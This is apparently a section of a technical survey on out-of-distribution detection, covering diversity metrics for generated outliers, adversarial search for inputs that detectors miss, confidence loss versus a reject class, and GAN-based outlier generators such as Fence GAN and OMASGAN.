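The Vendi score measures variety in a set of $n$ outliers without looking for exact duplicates. It uses a table $K$ of similarities between all pairs, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

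$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

It is 1 when all the outliers are identical and $n$ when no two have anything in common, so it measures the effective number of different outliers.

A high score doesn't guarantee good coverage. Suppose the relevant region is a ring around the normal data, divided into 100 equal arcs, and two outliers count as similar only if they lie in the same arc. If 100 outliers are spread evenly over a quarter of the ring, the score is 25 and coverage is 25%. If they instead lie along a straight line leading away from the normal data, so far apart that no two are similar, the score rises to 100, but at most one arc contains an outlier.

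The Calinski-Harabasz index measures how well a set of points separates into clusters. For $n$ points in $k$ clusters, where cluster $j$ has $n_j$ points and centre $c_j$, and $c$ is the centre of all the points, it is

$$\frac{\sum_j n_j\|c_j-c\|^2\,/\,(k-1)}{\sum_j\sum_{x\in j}\|x-c_j\|^2\,/\,(n-k)}.$$

The index's numerator grows as the clusters move apart, and its denominator shrinks as each cluster gets tighter, so a high value can come from collapse. For example, two clusters of 50 outliers, centred at $-10$ and $10$ on a line, with an average squared distance of 1 from their centres, have an index of 9,800. Moving every outlier 90% closer to its cluster's centre raises the index to 980,000, although the outliers have become less varied.

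The index is more useful for checking whether a pool of candidates falls into distinct groups, from which a developer could pick a varied set. Like the Vendi score, it does not depend on where the normal data lie.

### Recall and coverage need a reference

Two other metrics for generative models take location into account. Recall is the share of real inputs that lie close to at least one generated input, where "close" means within the distance from that generated input to its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour. The other metric, called coverage, is the share of real inputs that have a generated input closer than their own $k$-th nearest real neighbour.

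Both metrics compare the generated inputs with a reference set of real ones, such as real faces for a GAN that imitates faces. Outliers have no such reference set, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the normal data.

Measurements of how well generated outliers cover the possibilities can mislead if the reference set is a poor substitute for the full range of outliers. If the reference is the normal data, a generator that copies the normal data scores best. If it is a known OOD set such as house numbers, outliers that resemble house numbers score well even if they miss other kinds. In a two-dimensional toy problem, a researcher can scatter reference points around the normal data and measure coverage directly. For images, the result would depend on which part of the space outside the normal data the researcher chose as relevant.

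### Searching for inputs the detector accepts

A more direct approach is to look for gaps in the trained detector. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this, Evaluation via Generation (EvG), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*.

EvG starts from a set of OOD test images and defines a range of variations on them. In one version, the variations are rotations, shifts and similar distortions of each image, and in another they are changes of colour. In a third version, a GAN trained on the OOD set produces new images from 64 numbers. The search then looks for the variation that the detector is most confident is normal:

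1. It starts from a random variation and records the detector's score, where a higher score means "more likely OOD".
2. It changes the numbers that define the variation slightly and scores the new image.
3. It moves to the new image if the score is lower. If the score is higher by $\Delta$, it moves with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, which lets it escape from dead ends. With the setting $T=1$, it accepts an increase of 1 about 37% of the time.
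4. After 2,000 steps, it keeps the image with the lowest score.

Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 such searches per detector and compared the resulting images with 10,000 normal test images from CIFAR-10. The OOD sets were house numbers and celebrity faces. Six of the 14 detectors had an AUROC above 99% on ordinary house-number images. On the images from the GAN search, their AUROCs ranged from 16.9% to 89.3%.

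The table compares four of these methods. Outlier exposure, ROWL and ATOM train on auxiliary images. ROWL adds background classes to the classifier, and ATOM selects informative outliers. CSI uses no outliers. It learns a feature space from transformed versions of the normal images and compares inputs in that space.

| Detector | House numbers, ordinary | House numbers, after search | Faces, ordinary | Faces, after search |
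|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 62.0% | 99.2% | 73.6% |
| ROWL | 99.7% | 65.9% | 99.1% | 55.9% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 61.6% | 99.8% | 77.1% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 89.3% | 89.0% | 48.4% |

The detector trained with outlier exposure scored the most deceptive generated house number as more normal than about 8,200 of the 10,000 normal images. A threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject those normal images.

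The figures after the search describe the worst images found in thousands of attempts, so they don't predict error rates on ordinary inputs. They do show that a detector with near-perfect results on a fixed test set can still have large gaps in what it detects. The search can only find gaps near the OOD set it starts from, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect result would not guarantee detection of all OOD inputs. If the GAN used for the search has mode collapse, the search may miss gaps even near the starting set.

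One also can't tell from EvG what caused a gap. To attribute it to narrow outliers, one would have to train the same detector separately on a narrow set and a varied set, then run the search on both versions.

### A classifier trained only on house numbers

The clearest example of narrow outliers hurting detection is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Lee and colleagues used house numbers as the only outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The table shows the detection rates (100% minus the FPR95) from that experiment and those for a reject class trained on the same outliers.

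| OOD inputs | No outliers | Confidence loss | Reject class |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (new images) | 13.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| LSUN scenes | 14.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.8% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

A developer who tested the confidence-loss classifier only on new house numbers would think the problem was solved. The developer would not discover the mistake from classification accuracy either, because it rose slightly, from 80.1% to 80.6%.

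The result was similar with AlexNet, another convolutional network. Detection of house numbers rose from 12.8% to 99.6%, while detection of scenes fell from 10.7% to 8.1% and of noise from 6.7% to 1.0%. The losses on Tiny ImageNet and the scenes are small in both networks because detection was already poor. The main drawback is that detection on these two sets didn't improve. With outliers from the jointly trained GAN, the first network detected more than a third of the images in each set.

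In the reverse pairing, which used CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers for a house-number classifier, detection rose from about half to at least 99.9% on every test set, including random noise.

Swapping the two sets made the outliers more varied, because they were now photographs, but it also made the task easier, because digits differ from photographs in obvious ways. The two experiments therefore show that narrow outliers can fail badly, but not how much of the difference is due to their narrowness. A cleaner test would keep CIFAR-10 as the normal data and change only the variety of the outliers.

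### Why confidence can return beyond the outliers

Even outliers on every side of the normal data may not be enough for the confidence loss. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and each logit is a linear function of the input within each region. A straight line leading away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others keeps widening.

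For example, suppose there are two classes and the logits at distance $t$ in some direction are $0.3t-2$ and $0.1t$. At $t=10$, both logits are 1, so each class gets a probability of 50% and an outlier there adds nothing to the confidence loss. At $t=30$, the logits are 7 and 3, and the classifier gives the first class a probability of 98%. At $t=50$, it gives that class more than 99.9%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that these networks become highly confident far from the training data in almost every direction. The proof requires only that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in a region. Dividing all logits by a constant doesn't help, because the gap between them still grows without limit. The paper also shows that networks built from functions that fade with distance from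 the training data give all classes nearly equal probabilities far away.

Vernekar and colleagues applied the argument to the confidence loss. A network's predictions stay uncertain at any distance only if at least two classes tie for the steepest slope in every region that extends to infinity, and nothing in the training enforces this.

One experiment tested the idea on two Gaussian clusters in a plane, with outliers placed just around the clusters. The classifier trained with the confidence loss assigned high confidence to many test points far from the clusters. Other network sizes gave similar results, and sigmoid units, whose output is bounded, showed a weaker version of the same effect. When the outliers were scattered over the whole test area instead, the confidence loss worked well.

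This seems to contradict the two-dimensional example of Lee and colleagues, where low confidence spread outwards from outliers near the data, but the network of Vernekar and colleagues had to extrapolate further. Both papers tested the classifier on a box with sides of 100. The outliers of Lee and colleagues filled a box with sides of 40, while those of Vernekar and colleagues stayed close to the clusters.

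Hein et al. and Vernekar et al. both point out that the proof doesn't carry over directly to images. Pixel values have a fixed range, usually from 0 to 1, so a line leading away from the normal data eventually leaves the range of valid images, possibly before one logit gets far ahead of the others.

Even for images within that range, high confidence can return close to the outliers. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the distance from an all-black to an all-white image is about 55, and a lead of 4 over a single rival logit is enough for 98% confidence. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to have low confidence on noise images and found that they still made confident predictions on slightly altered versions of the noise. They reduced the problem by searching around each noise image for the one that the classifier was most confident about, and training on that image instead.

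### Confidence loss or reject class

The theorem also holds for a classifier with a reject class. Some output approaches 100% far from the data, but this is harmless if that output is the reject class. Adding a reject logit of $0.5t-2$ to the example above gives the reject class 79% at $t=10$ and 99.7% at $t=30$, so detection improves with distance.

In Vernekar and colleagues' two-dimensional test, a reject class trained with outliers just around the clusters correctly labelled distant OOD points. This requires the reject logit to have the steepest slope, which they can't guarantee training will produce. They expect the outcome to depend on how well the outliers follow the boundary. On a side without outliers, a normal class may have the steepest slope, and the classifier then accepts distant inputs with high confidence.

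That dependence may explain why the reject class did so badly when house numbers were the only training outliers. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting to those outliers. They describe the comparison as using a house-number classifier, but the figures match those they report elsewhere in the paper for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

The way Lee and colleagues scored inputs may also have contributed. They scored inputs to the reject-class network as one minus the probability of the reject class, which ignores whether the network is unsure which of the ten normal classes to choose. A scene that looks half like a ship and half like a lorry would get a low score from the confidence-loss classifier, but could still get nearly 100% from the reject-class network. Using the reject-class network's highest normal-class probability as the score would have separated the effect of training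 from that of scoring, but they didn't report those results.

The evidence favours the confidence loss when the outliers are narrow. The argument for the reject class depends on the outliers surrounding the normal data, and its only direct support is pictures of two-dimensional examples.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, compares the two losses. It describes a reject class as a rough upper bound on achievable performance when the developer knows the OOD distribution during training, and calls that knowledge a demanding assumption. Adding the class disrupted the features of an already fine-tuned network, so the study retrained the reject-class version from general-purpose weights.

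*AOE* (2026) argues that the confidence loss's uniform target, which pushes outliers toward equal class probabilities, can reduce their separation from normal data. Its analysis finds that a moderate reduction in the differences between logits helps, but an excessive one hurts. *AOE* therefore divides the network's own logits by a temperature above 1 and uses the resulting probabilities as the target. With two classes, logits of 4 and 0 and a temperature of 4, the target is 73% and 27% instead of 50% each. A poor result with the confidence loss may therefore be due to the uniform target as well as the choice of outliers.

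### When a few outliers are enough

The strongest evidence that detectors don't need wide coverage comes from experiments with very few outliers. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) trained detectors on a single normal class, such as cars, and tested whether they could detect the other classes in the same dataset. The training outliers were random photographs from a separate collection that excluded the test classes.

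On 30 ImageNet classes, an ordinary classifier needed only 64 random outliers to beat the best earlier AUROC, 85.7%. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* repeated the comparison in 2022, when the best earlier AUROC had risen to 91.6%, and found that about 256 outliers were enough to beat it. With the full set of outliers, the classifier reached 97.7%.

Ruff and colleagues found that detection improved when they drew outliers from more classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. However, one class was already enough for good results. A classifier trained to tell cars from beavers was also good at detecting images that weren't cars, although the test included no beavers.

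*Exposing Outlier Exposure* reduced the set of training outliers to a single image. The best image gave an average AUROC of 79.3% over ten ImageNet classes. This shows what one image can do in principle, but the image was selected using the test results, which a developer couldn't do in practice. For an ordinary classifier on the same classes, AUROC fell from 75.5% with the best single outlier to 26.3% with the worst.

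Even with a single outlier, the network saw many versions of the image during training, produced by random crops, flips, colour changes and pixel noise.

The 79.3% came from a hypersphere classifier, which pulls normal data towards a central point in feature space and pushes outliers away from it. If $z$ is the feature vector, the probability of being normal is $e^{-\|z\|^2}$, so the accepted region is a closed ball. This loss gives the detector some basis for rejecting inputs even in directions without training outliers. It beat the ordinary classifier with very few outliers, but the ordinary classifier overtook it at 8 on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet.

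In the search for the best and worst single outliers, surprisingly, images with colours similar to the normal class appeared more often among the worst. Closeness to the normal data may therefore be a poor way to choose outliers when there are only a few, although Lee and colleagues recommend it for larger sets.

Ruff and colleagues think natural photographs are so informative because they contain features at many scales, from overall shapes to fine textures. To test this, they blurred 64 outliers to remove fine detail, and detection worsened quickly even with slight blurring. On handwritten digits, which have little fine detail, an ordinary classifier needed many outliers, while the hypersphere classifier did well with one.

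The results also depend on the task:

- **Several normal classes.** When *Exposing Outlier Exposure* treated all but one class as normal, the detectors needed more outliers to do well.
- **Textures.** More random photographs made little difference, and the best detector trained from scratch reached only 73.3%.
- **Manufacturing defects.** With the full set of random photographs, the hypersphere classifier reached about 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%. The best specialised method reached about 99%.

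These conditions help explain why training on a few outliers worked while training on house numbers failed. Lee and colleagues had more than 73,000 images of house numbers, far more than 256. But a few hundred random photographs contain many kinds of shapes and textures, while the house numbers contain mostly digits. The beaver images also came from one class, but they share fur, grass and other natural detail with the test images. So the number of outliers, or even of outlier classes, is a poor measure of how much of the relevant variation they contain. Lee and colleagues also had to separate ten normal classes from everything else, which is harder than separating one.

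Features learned in earlier training can further reduce the need for outliers. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, by comparing each image with the name of the normal class and with the phrase "a photo of something". Without training on normal images or outliers from the benchmark, CLIP reached 98.5% on CIFAR-10. It reached only 59.0% on handwritten digits, but fine-tuning on normal digits, with letters as outliers, raised this to 96.0%.

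More recent work still finds that the choice of outliers matters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with and without the TIN-597 outliers. The outliers improved detection on most test sets with unfamiliar classes, but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits differ so much from natural images. They also lowered classification accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered images of the normal classes, which the classifier should still handle.

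*RODEO* (2025) studies detectors under attack, where someone alters an input to fool them. It says that outliers in this setting need to be diverse, conceptually different from the normal data, and similar to it in other respects. Its outliers, made with a text-to-image model, improved detection considerably, especially under attack. Since they were designed to have all of these properties, the improvement doesn't show how much diversity contributed.

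## Can an adversarial generator be made to spread its outliers?

The joint objective of Lee and colleagues does little to make the generator's outliers varied. Researchers have tried to increase variety by adding a loss term that rewards spread, training several generators or discriminators together, and changing the region where the generator is trained to place its outliers.

### Fence GAN and the distance from the centre

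Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019), in *Fence GAN*, changed the GAN losses so that the outliers would form a fence around the normal data. Their detector is the discriminator itself. The generator minimises

$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big|\alpha-D(G(z_i))\big|}_{\text{encirclement}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|G(z_i)-\mu\|}}_{\text{dispersion}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the $N$ outputs in a batch. The encirclement loss is lowest for outputs that the discriminator scores at exactly $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$, an output scored 0.9 adds $-0.9$ to the sum and one scored 0.51 adds $-4.6$. Outputs among the normal data should score above $\alpha$ and distant ones below it, so both kinds have to move towards the edge. The dispersion loss falls as the outputs move away from their common centre.

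The discriminator minimises $-\log D(x)-\gamma\log(1-D(G(z)))$, with $\gamma$ at most 1. A small $\gamma$ weights errors on normal data more heavily than errors on outliers, so the boundary is less likely to bend into the normal data when the outliers are close to it.

Ngo and colleagues concede that the encirclement loss alone may leave the outliers on a small part of the boundary. For an unrestricted discriminator, one can calculate how small (the calculation is original here). The best discriminator is $D^*=p/(p+\gamma q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are again the densities of normal data and outliers. It equals $\alpha$ where

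$$\frac{q}{p}=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\gamma}.$$

For handwritten digits, Ngo and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 0.1, which gives a ratio of 90. The outliers can therefore satisfy the encirclement loss perfectly in any region that holds one ninetieth of the normal data, whether that region is a thin rim around the data or a patch on one side.

The dispersion loss has to prevent the patch, but it only partly does. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 1 and all the outliers lie on it. Whether they are evenly spaced or form two tight clumps at opposite ends, their centre is in the middle of the circle and their mean distance from it is 1, so the loss is the same for both arrangements. It rules out only a single clump, whose points all lie close to their own centre.

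The table adds a half circle and two other measures of spread. Each clump takes up 1% of the circle.

| Arrangement | Share of circle covered | Mean distance from centre | Mean distance between pairs | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, whole circle | 100% | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.84 |
| Even, half circle | 50% | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| Two opposite clumps | 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2.07 |
| One clump | 1% | 0.02 | 0.02 | −2.77 |

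The two clumps get a better dispersion loss than the half circle, which covers 25 times as much. On a longer boundary, clumps can also score better than complete coverage. On an ellipse with radii of 3 and 1, evenly spaced outliers have a mean distance of about 1.9, compared with 3 for two clumps at the far ends.

### What Fence GAN achieved

Ngo and colleagues first tried the method on a single two-dimensional Gaussian cluster. With the best settings, the outliers formed a tight ring. With other settings, they gathered in one small region, formed a loose ring far from the data, or mixed with the normal points.

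They then tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and KDD99 (network connections). For the image datasets, nine classes were normal and the tenth was the anomaly. Most connections in KDD99 are attacks, so attacks were treated as normal and the detector had to find the ordinary connections.

| Data | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 30 | 0.1 | Best of the compared methods for nine of ten digits |
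| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | Best for nine of ten classes, with AUROC of at least 60% for every class |
| KDD99 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.5 | F1 score of 0.95, against 0.94 for the best earlier method |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found. On KDD99, Fence GAN's lead is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.02 over its ten runs. An AUROC of 60% is not far above chance.

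When ships were the anomaly in CIFAR-10, the discriminator gave them an average score of 0.521, and gave aeroplanes, a normal class, 0.505. The generated images averaged 0.543, close to the target of 0.5, but their individual scores did not cluster near the target and were spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. Ngo and colleagues think this did little harm to detection.

The encirclement loss may itself cause some of that scatter. Its slope with respect to the score is $1/(D-\alpha)$, which has magnitude 10 at a distance of 0.1 from the target and 100 at a distance of 0.01. An output close to the target therefore receives a larger gradient and can overshoot.

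No test on real data uses $\beta=0$, so the results can't show whether the dispersion loss helped. Its effect on images may be modest. With $\beta=30$, raising the mean distance from 10 to 20 lowers the generator's loss by 1.5. The generator can get the same reduction without spreading its outputs, by cutting every score's distance from $\alpha$ by a factor of 4.5.

### Distances between pairs

One could instead reward the average distance between pairs of outliers. The full circle then scores higher than two clumps, 1.27 to 1.00, but the clumps still score higher than the half circle. Squaring the distances removes the full circle's advantage over the clumps, because the average squared distance between pairs is always twice the average squared distance from the centre, which is the same for both.

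A penalty that grows sharply when two outliers nearly coincide works better. Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *OMASGAN*, use a scattering term of this kind. For a generator $B$ and a batch of $N$ random inputs, the penalty on output $i$ is

$$s_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\|z_i-z_j\|}{\|B(z_i)-B(z_j)\|}.$$

Two random inputs that are 10 apart add 2 to the sum if their outputs are 5 apart, and 1,000 if their outputs are 0.01 apart. In the two-clump arrangement, about half of all pairs have both outputs in the same clump, so the penalty is very large.

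The penalty also falls when the outliers move outwards. Doubling every distance between outputs halves the penalty, whether or not the outliers surround the normal data. Any such penalty therefore needs a second term that keeps the outliers close to the normal data.

### Entropy and the complement generator

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For an even spread over a region, it is the logarithm of the region's size, so it ranks all four arrangements in the table by coverage. Like the distances, it does not depend on location. Half of a circle of radius 2 is as long as a whole circle of radius 1, so even spreads over the two have the same entropy.

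Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, combined entropy with an estimate of where the normal data lie. They were training a classifier with few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The discriminator has one output for each of the $K$ classes and one for a reject class, which is for generated inputs.

"Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN" proves that a generator that copies the data perfectly does not necessarily improve a semi-supervised classifier. The useful generator is a complement generator, whose outputs fill the space between and around the classes. These outputs cover all of a bounded, convex part of feature space except the regions where some class is dense.

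The theory also bounds the logits when the generated points cover the complement. It assumes that the reject logit is fixed at zero, that no class has a weight vector longer than $C$, that every point of the complement lies within $\epsilon$ of some generated point, and that the classifier rejects all generated points. Then every normal class has a logit below $C\epsilon$ throughout the complement, because the logit is negative at the nearby generated point and can rise by at most $C\epsilon$ over a distance of $\epsilon$. With $C=2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the logits stay below 0.2.

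This is the kind of guarantee a detector needs, but it assumes the coverage that the generator is supposed to provide.

As printed in *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), the generator's loss is

$$-H(q)+\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\log p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[p(x)>\epsilon]\big]+\big\|\mathbb{E}_{G}[h(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[h(x)]\big\|^2$$

Here $H(q)$ is the entropy of the outliers, $\epsilon$ is now a density threshold, $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $h(x)$ is a vector of features. The second term discourages outputs where normal data are dense. The third, called feature matching, keeps the average features of the outputs near those of the normal data.

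Setting the derivative to zero shows that, in a bounded space, the ideal generator for the first two terms spreads its outputs evenly over the whole region where $p$ is below the threshold. Above the threshold, its density is proportional to $1/p$, so the outputs thin out as normal data become denser. Unlike the GAN part of the joint objective, this loss penalises a missing side.

Feature matching alone does not make a generator spread its outliers. If normal data have a feature value of $-1$ in one class and $+1$ in the other, and the classes are the same size, a generator that always produces 0 matches the average. Dai and colleagues saw this kind of collapse in their high-dimensional experiments. They point out that where a collapsed generator produces no samples, the discriminator's predictions depend entirely on how smoothly the network extrapolates. *ScarceGAN* (2025), a method for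 identifying a rare class, also aims for a complement generator, but trains it to match average features in the discriminator.

Entropy is hard to use in practice because a GAN produces samples but no formula for their density, so the entropy can't be computed directly. The feature space also changes throughout training. As one remedy, Dai and colleagues measure entropy in the input space, using an extra network trained to recover $z$ from the output $G(z)$. The network's error gives a bound on the entropy, because it can't recover $z$ when many random vectors lead to the same output. However, it could also recover $z$ from tiny differences between images that look nearly the same.

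The density $p$ is another weak point. Dai and colleagues take it from PixelCNN++, a separate model that they train on the normal data and then freeze. Dionelis and colleagues note in *OMASGAN* that generative models sometimes assign high likelihood to OOD inputs. If PixelCNN++ does this, the loss would keep generated outliers away from those inputs, and the detector would have no training examples there.

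In a two-dimensional test, Dai and colleagues built a complement generator by hand, scattering points uniformly over a box and deleting those that fell on the data. The resulting classifier had almost perfect boundaries, both between classes and around them. This supports the theory, but uniform scattering fails in high dimensions. Their full method achieved the best results yet on MNIST, Street View House Numbers and CIFAR-10 among methods with the same discriminator, but those tests measured classification, not OOD detection.

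*How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) disputes that the optimal generator is a complement generator. It also argues that a generator of limited size can't be expected to produce every possible fake input, and that classification needs only a generated point whose features are a linear combination of those of two real points, at least one of them labelled. This weaker requirement may be enough to separate two classes, since one fake point between them can push the boundary into the gap. It helps little with detection, because OOD inputs can also lie on the far sides of both classes.

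### Several generators

Liu and colleagues' GAN method uses the discriminator as the detector and has two versions, SO-GAAL with one generator and MO-GAAL with several.

SO-GAAL shows how collapse can ruin a detector that worked earlier in training. In a two-dimensional example, AUROC was 100% during the first 100 iterations, while the generated outliers were still scattered. The boundary remained good for about another 100. Accuracy then fell sharply as the generator and discriminator approached equilibrium, because the generated outliers had gathered in or near part of the normal data. Normal points there had more generated outliers around them than the real anomalies did, so the discriminator rated those normal points as more suspicious. Stopping earlier would have avoided this, but a developer without labelled anomalies can't tell when to stop.

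MO-GAAL gives each generator a different target. In each round of training, it does the following:

1. It updates the discriminator on normal data and on outliers from all the generators.
2. It ranks the normal data by discriminator score and divides them into as many equal groups as there are generators.
3. It takes the lowest score in each group as the target for one generator.
4. It trains that generator to produce outliers with the target score.

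Each generator therefore has its own version of Fence GAN's $\alpha$. At equilibrium, the generators stop training and the discriminator keeps training until it barely changes.

The grouping relies on the assumption that points with similar scores are likely to lie close together, which can fail. If two clusters on opposite sides of the space both score around 0.6, they fall into the same group, and a generator can reach its target near one cluster without producing anything near the other. A generator's loss also doesn't reward spread among its own outputs, so ten generators that have each collapsed to a point still provide only ten clumps, although that is better than one.

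Liu and colleagues compared both versions with uniform scattering on 14 datasets of 8 to 5,408 features. The averages here are calculated from their results. The nearest-neighbour method needs no outliers and scores each input by its distance to a nearby data point.

| Method | Average AUROC, 14 datasets | AUROC on WDBC |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform scattering | 69.9% | 94.7% |
| SO-GAAL, one generator | 71.0% | 3.3% |
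| MO-GAAL, ten generators | 84.8% | 96.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.8% | 92.3% |

WDBC contains measurements of breast tumours, with 357 benign cases as normal data and 10 malignant ones as anomalies. An AUROC of 3.3% means SO-GAAL ranked almost every malignant case as more normal than almost every benign one. Uniform scattering did well, so the collapsed generator was much worse than no generator. Without WDBC, the averages are 76.2% for one generator and 83.9% for ten, so the benefit of several generators doesn't depend on that one failure. MO-GAAL did better than SO-GAAL on 13 of the 14 datasets.

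As the number of generators increased from 1 to 25, the average rose from about 70% to 84% and then levelled off. This is the best evidence in this group of methods that a remedy for collapse improves detection, because the comparison changes little else. However, ten generators also have ten times as many weights as one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more generators from the effect of more weights. Liu and colleagues tried generators with more layers, but not a single generator as large as ten combined.

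The practical gain is smaller than the comparison with SO-GAAL suggests. MO-GAAL had the best average rank but did not differ significantly from nearest neighbours, a much simpler method. However, Liu and colleagues gave the competing methods an advantage by using each one's best parameter settings on each dataset.

### Several discriminators

*Generative Subspace Adversarial Active Learning for Outlier Detection in Multiple Views* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Arzamasov and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach, using one generator and many discriminators. Each discriminator in the method, called GSAAL, receives a random subset of the features. Some anomalies are visible only in such a subset. For example, a person's height and weight may each be ordinary but unusual together, and a discriminator that also receives dozens of irrelevant measurements can miss this.

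The generator is trained against all the discriminators at once. If its outputs collapse in one subset of features, the discriminator for that subset can detect the collapse even when the others can't. By default, GSAAL uses $2\sqrt d$ discriminators for $d$ features, or about 15 for 60 features. Its detection score is the average of their outputs.

GSAAL's use of multiple discriminators makes the generator's outputs more varied but doesn't place them around the normal data. At the optimum, the outputs have the same distribution as the normal data in every chosen subset of features, and each discriminator outputs one half. The paper then claims that further training against the fixed generator makes each discriminator's output equal to the density of the normal data. That contradicts its own formula for the best discriminator, whose output remains one half wherever the two distributions agree.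 So if GSAAL detects anomalies well, it must be because real training stops short of the optimum or because the networks extrapolate usefully to places without data.

In tests with two related features and 58 noise features, GSAAL's boundary followed the shape that the two related features formed, such as a banana. On 22 real datasets, Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues trained each method on 80% of the normal data and tested it on the rest plus the anomalies. GSAAL beat MO-GAAL on 17 of the 20 datasets where both ran, with an average AUROC of 76.8% against 65.7%.

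Nearest neighbours averaged 79.5% on the same 20 datasets. GSAAL had the best median rank over all the datasets, but its advantage over nearest neighbours was not statistically significant. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues restrict the method to tabular data. Their image datasets consist of feature vectors from a pretrained network, so the generator never produced an image.

### Aiming at confident mistakes

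Sricharan and Srivastava (2018) reversed the shared penalty in the joint objective, so that the generator is trained to produce outliers that the classifier labels with confidence. This moves the outliers to regions where training can still improve the classifier.

The reversal makes each outlier more useful without making a batch more varied. Each generator update can still cluster the outputs, now where the classifier is most confident. As the classifier learns, the outputs shift elsewhere and may cover the whole boundary over time, unless the classifier forgets the earlier regions. The classifier is also usually most confident on the normal data, so another term in the loss must keep the outliers away from that data.

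Hein and colleagues used a similar principle without a generator, training on the point near each noise image where the classifier was most confident. Each search starts from a different image and stays near it, so the results can't all end up in one place. This suggests that the collapse comes less from searching for confident mistakes than from using a single network to produce them all.

### Boundary models: TailGAN and OMASGAN

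Another group of methods first learns the normal data and then looks for its boundary. This avoids the conflict in Fence GAN, where the two goals compete within one adversarial game.

*Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)* (Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris, 2021) starts with a GAN that can estimate the probability density of its outputs. It copies that generator's weights into a second generator, then trains the copy with four loss terms. One penalises high density, which moves the outputs off the normal data, and another penalises distance from that data, which keeps them near it. The other two, an entropy term and a scattering term, are meant to spread the outputs out.

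The paper states that TailGAN addresses mode collapse, but its evidence comes from the first GAN, which imitates normal data, rather than the second, which generates the outliers. It shows that the first GAN's samples include all ten digits and plots how often each class appears. For the second generator, the paper reports that all four loss terms fall during training and that detection is competitive with earlier methods. It doesn't compare versions with and without the entropy or scattering term, or measure how much of the boundary the outliers cover.

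OMASGAN avoids the need for a density estimate. Its boundary generator $B$ minimises

$$-m(B,G)+\mu\,d(B,G)+\nu\,s(B,z)$$

where $G$ is a GAN that has already learned the normal data. The first term rewards a large statistical divergence between the outliers and the output of $G$, the second penalises each outlier's distance from the nearest output of $G$, and the third is the scattering term given above. For MNIST, the weights are $\mu=0.2$ and $\nu=0.25$.

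As in the joint objective, the Jensen-Shannon divergence estimated by an ideal discriminator is the same wherever the outliers lie, as long as they are outside the normal data. Outliers close to any part of the normal data satisfy the distance term. Their variety therefore depends almost entirely on the scattering term.

After training $B$, OMASGAN trains a new generator of normal data that avoids the boundary outliers, then a discriminator that separates those outliers from normal data. Dionelis and colleagues compared average AUROC at different stages, holding out one class as the anomaly each time.

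| Stage | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First GAN only | 59% | 57% |
| After retraining with boundary outliers | 71% | 64% |
| With the final discriminator | 84% | 71% |

The boundary outliers and the stages built on them clearly helped. The comparison doesn't show that variety caused the improvement, because it includes no version with only the scattering term removed. A version trained on a narrow set of boundary outliers might have improved almost as much.

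Dionelis and colleagues nevertheless write that the scattering term eliminates mode collapse. They support this with a plot of synthetic data in which the outliers surround separate clusters, and with the theorem that a continuous loss on a closed and bounded set of weights has a minimum. The theorem doesn't establish what the outliers look like at the minimum, or that training will find it. The scattering term also isn't continuous where it matters, because it becomes infinite when two outputs coincide.

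Methods without a generator did as well or better on a related test, which used a single CIFAR-10 class as normal data. OMASGAN reached an average AUROC of 85%. GOAD, which learns to recognise transformations of normal images, was about 2.3% better than a version of OMASGAN with extra image augmentation.

### Tuning and instability

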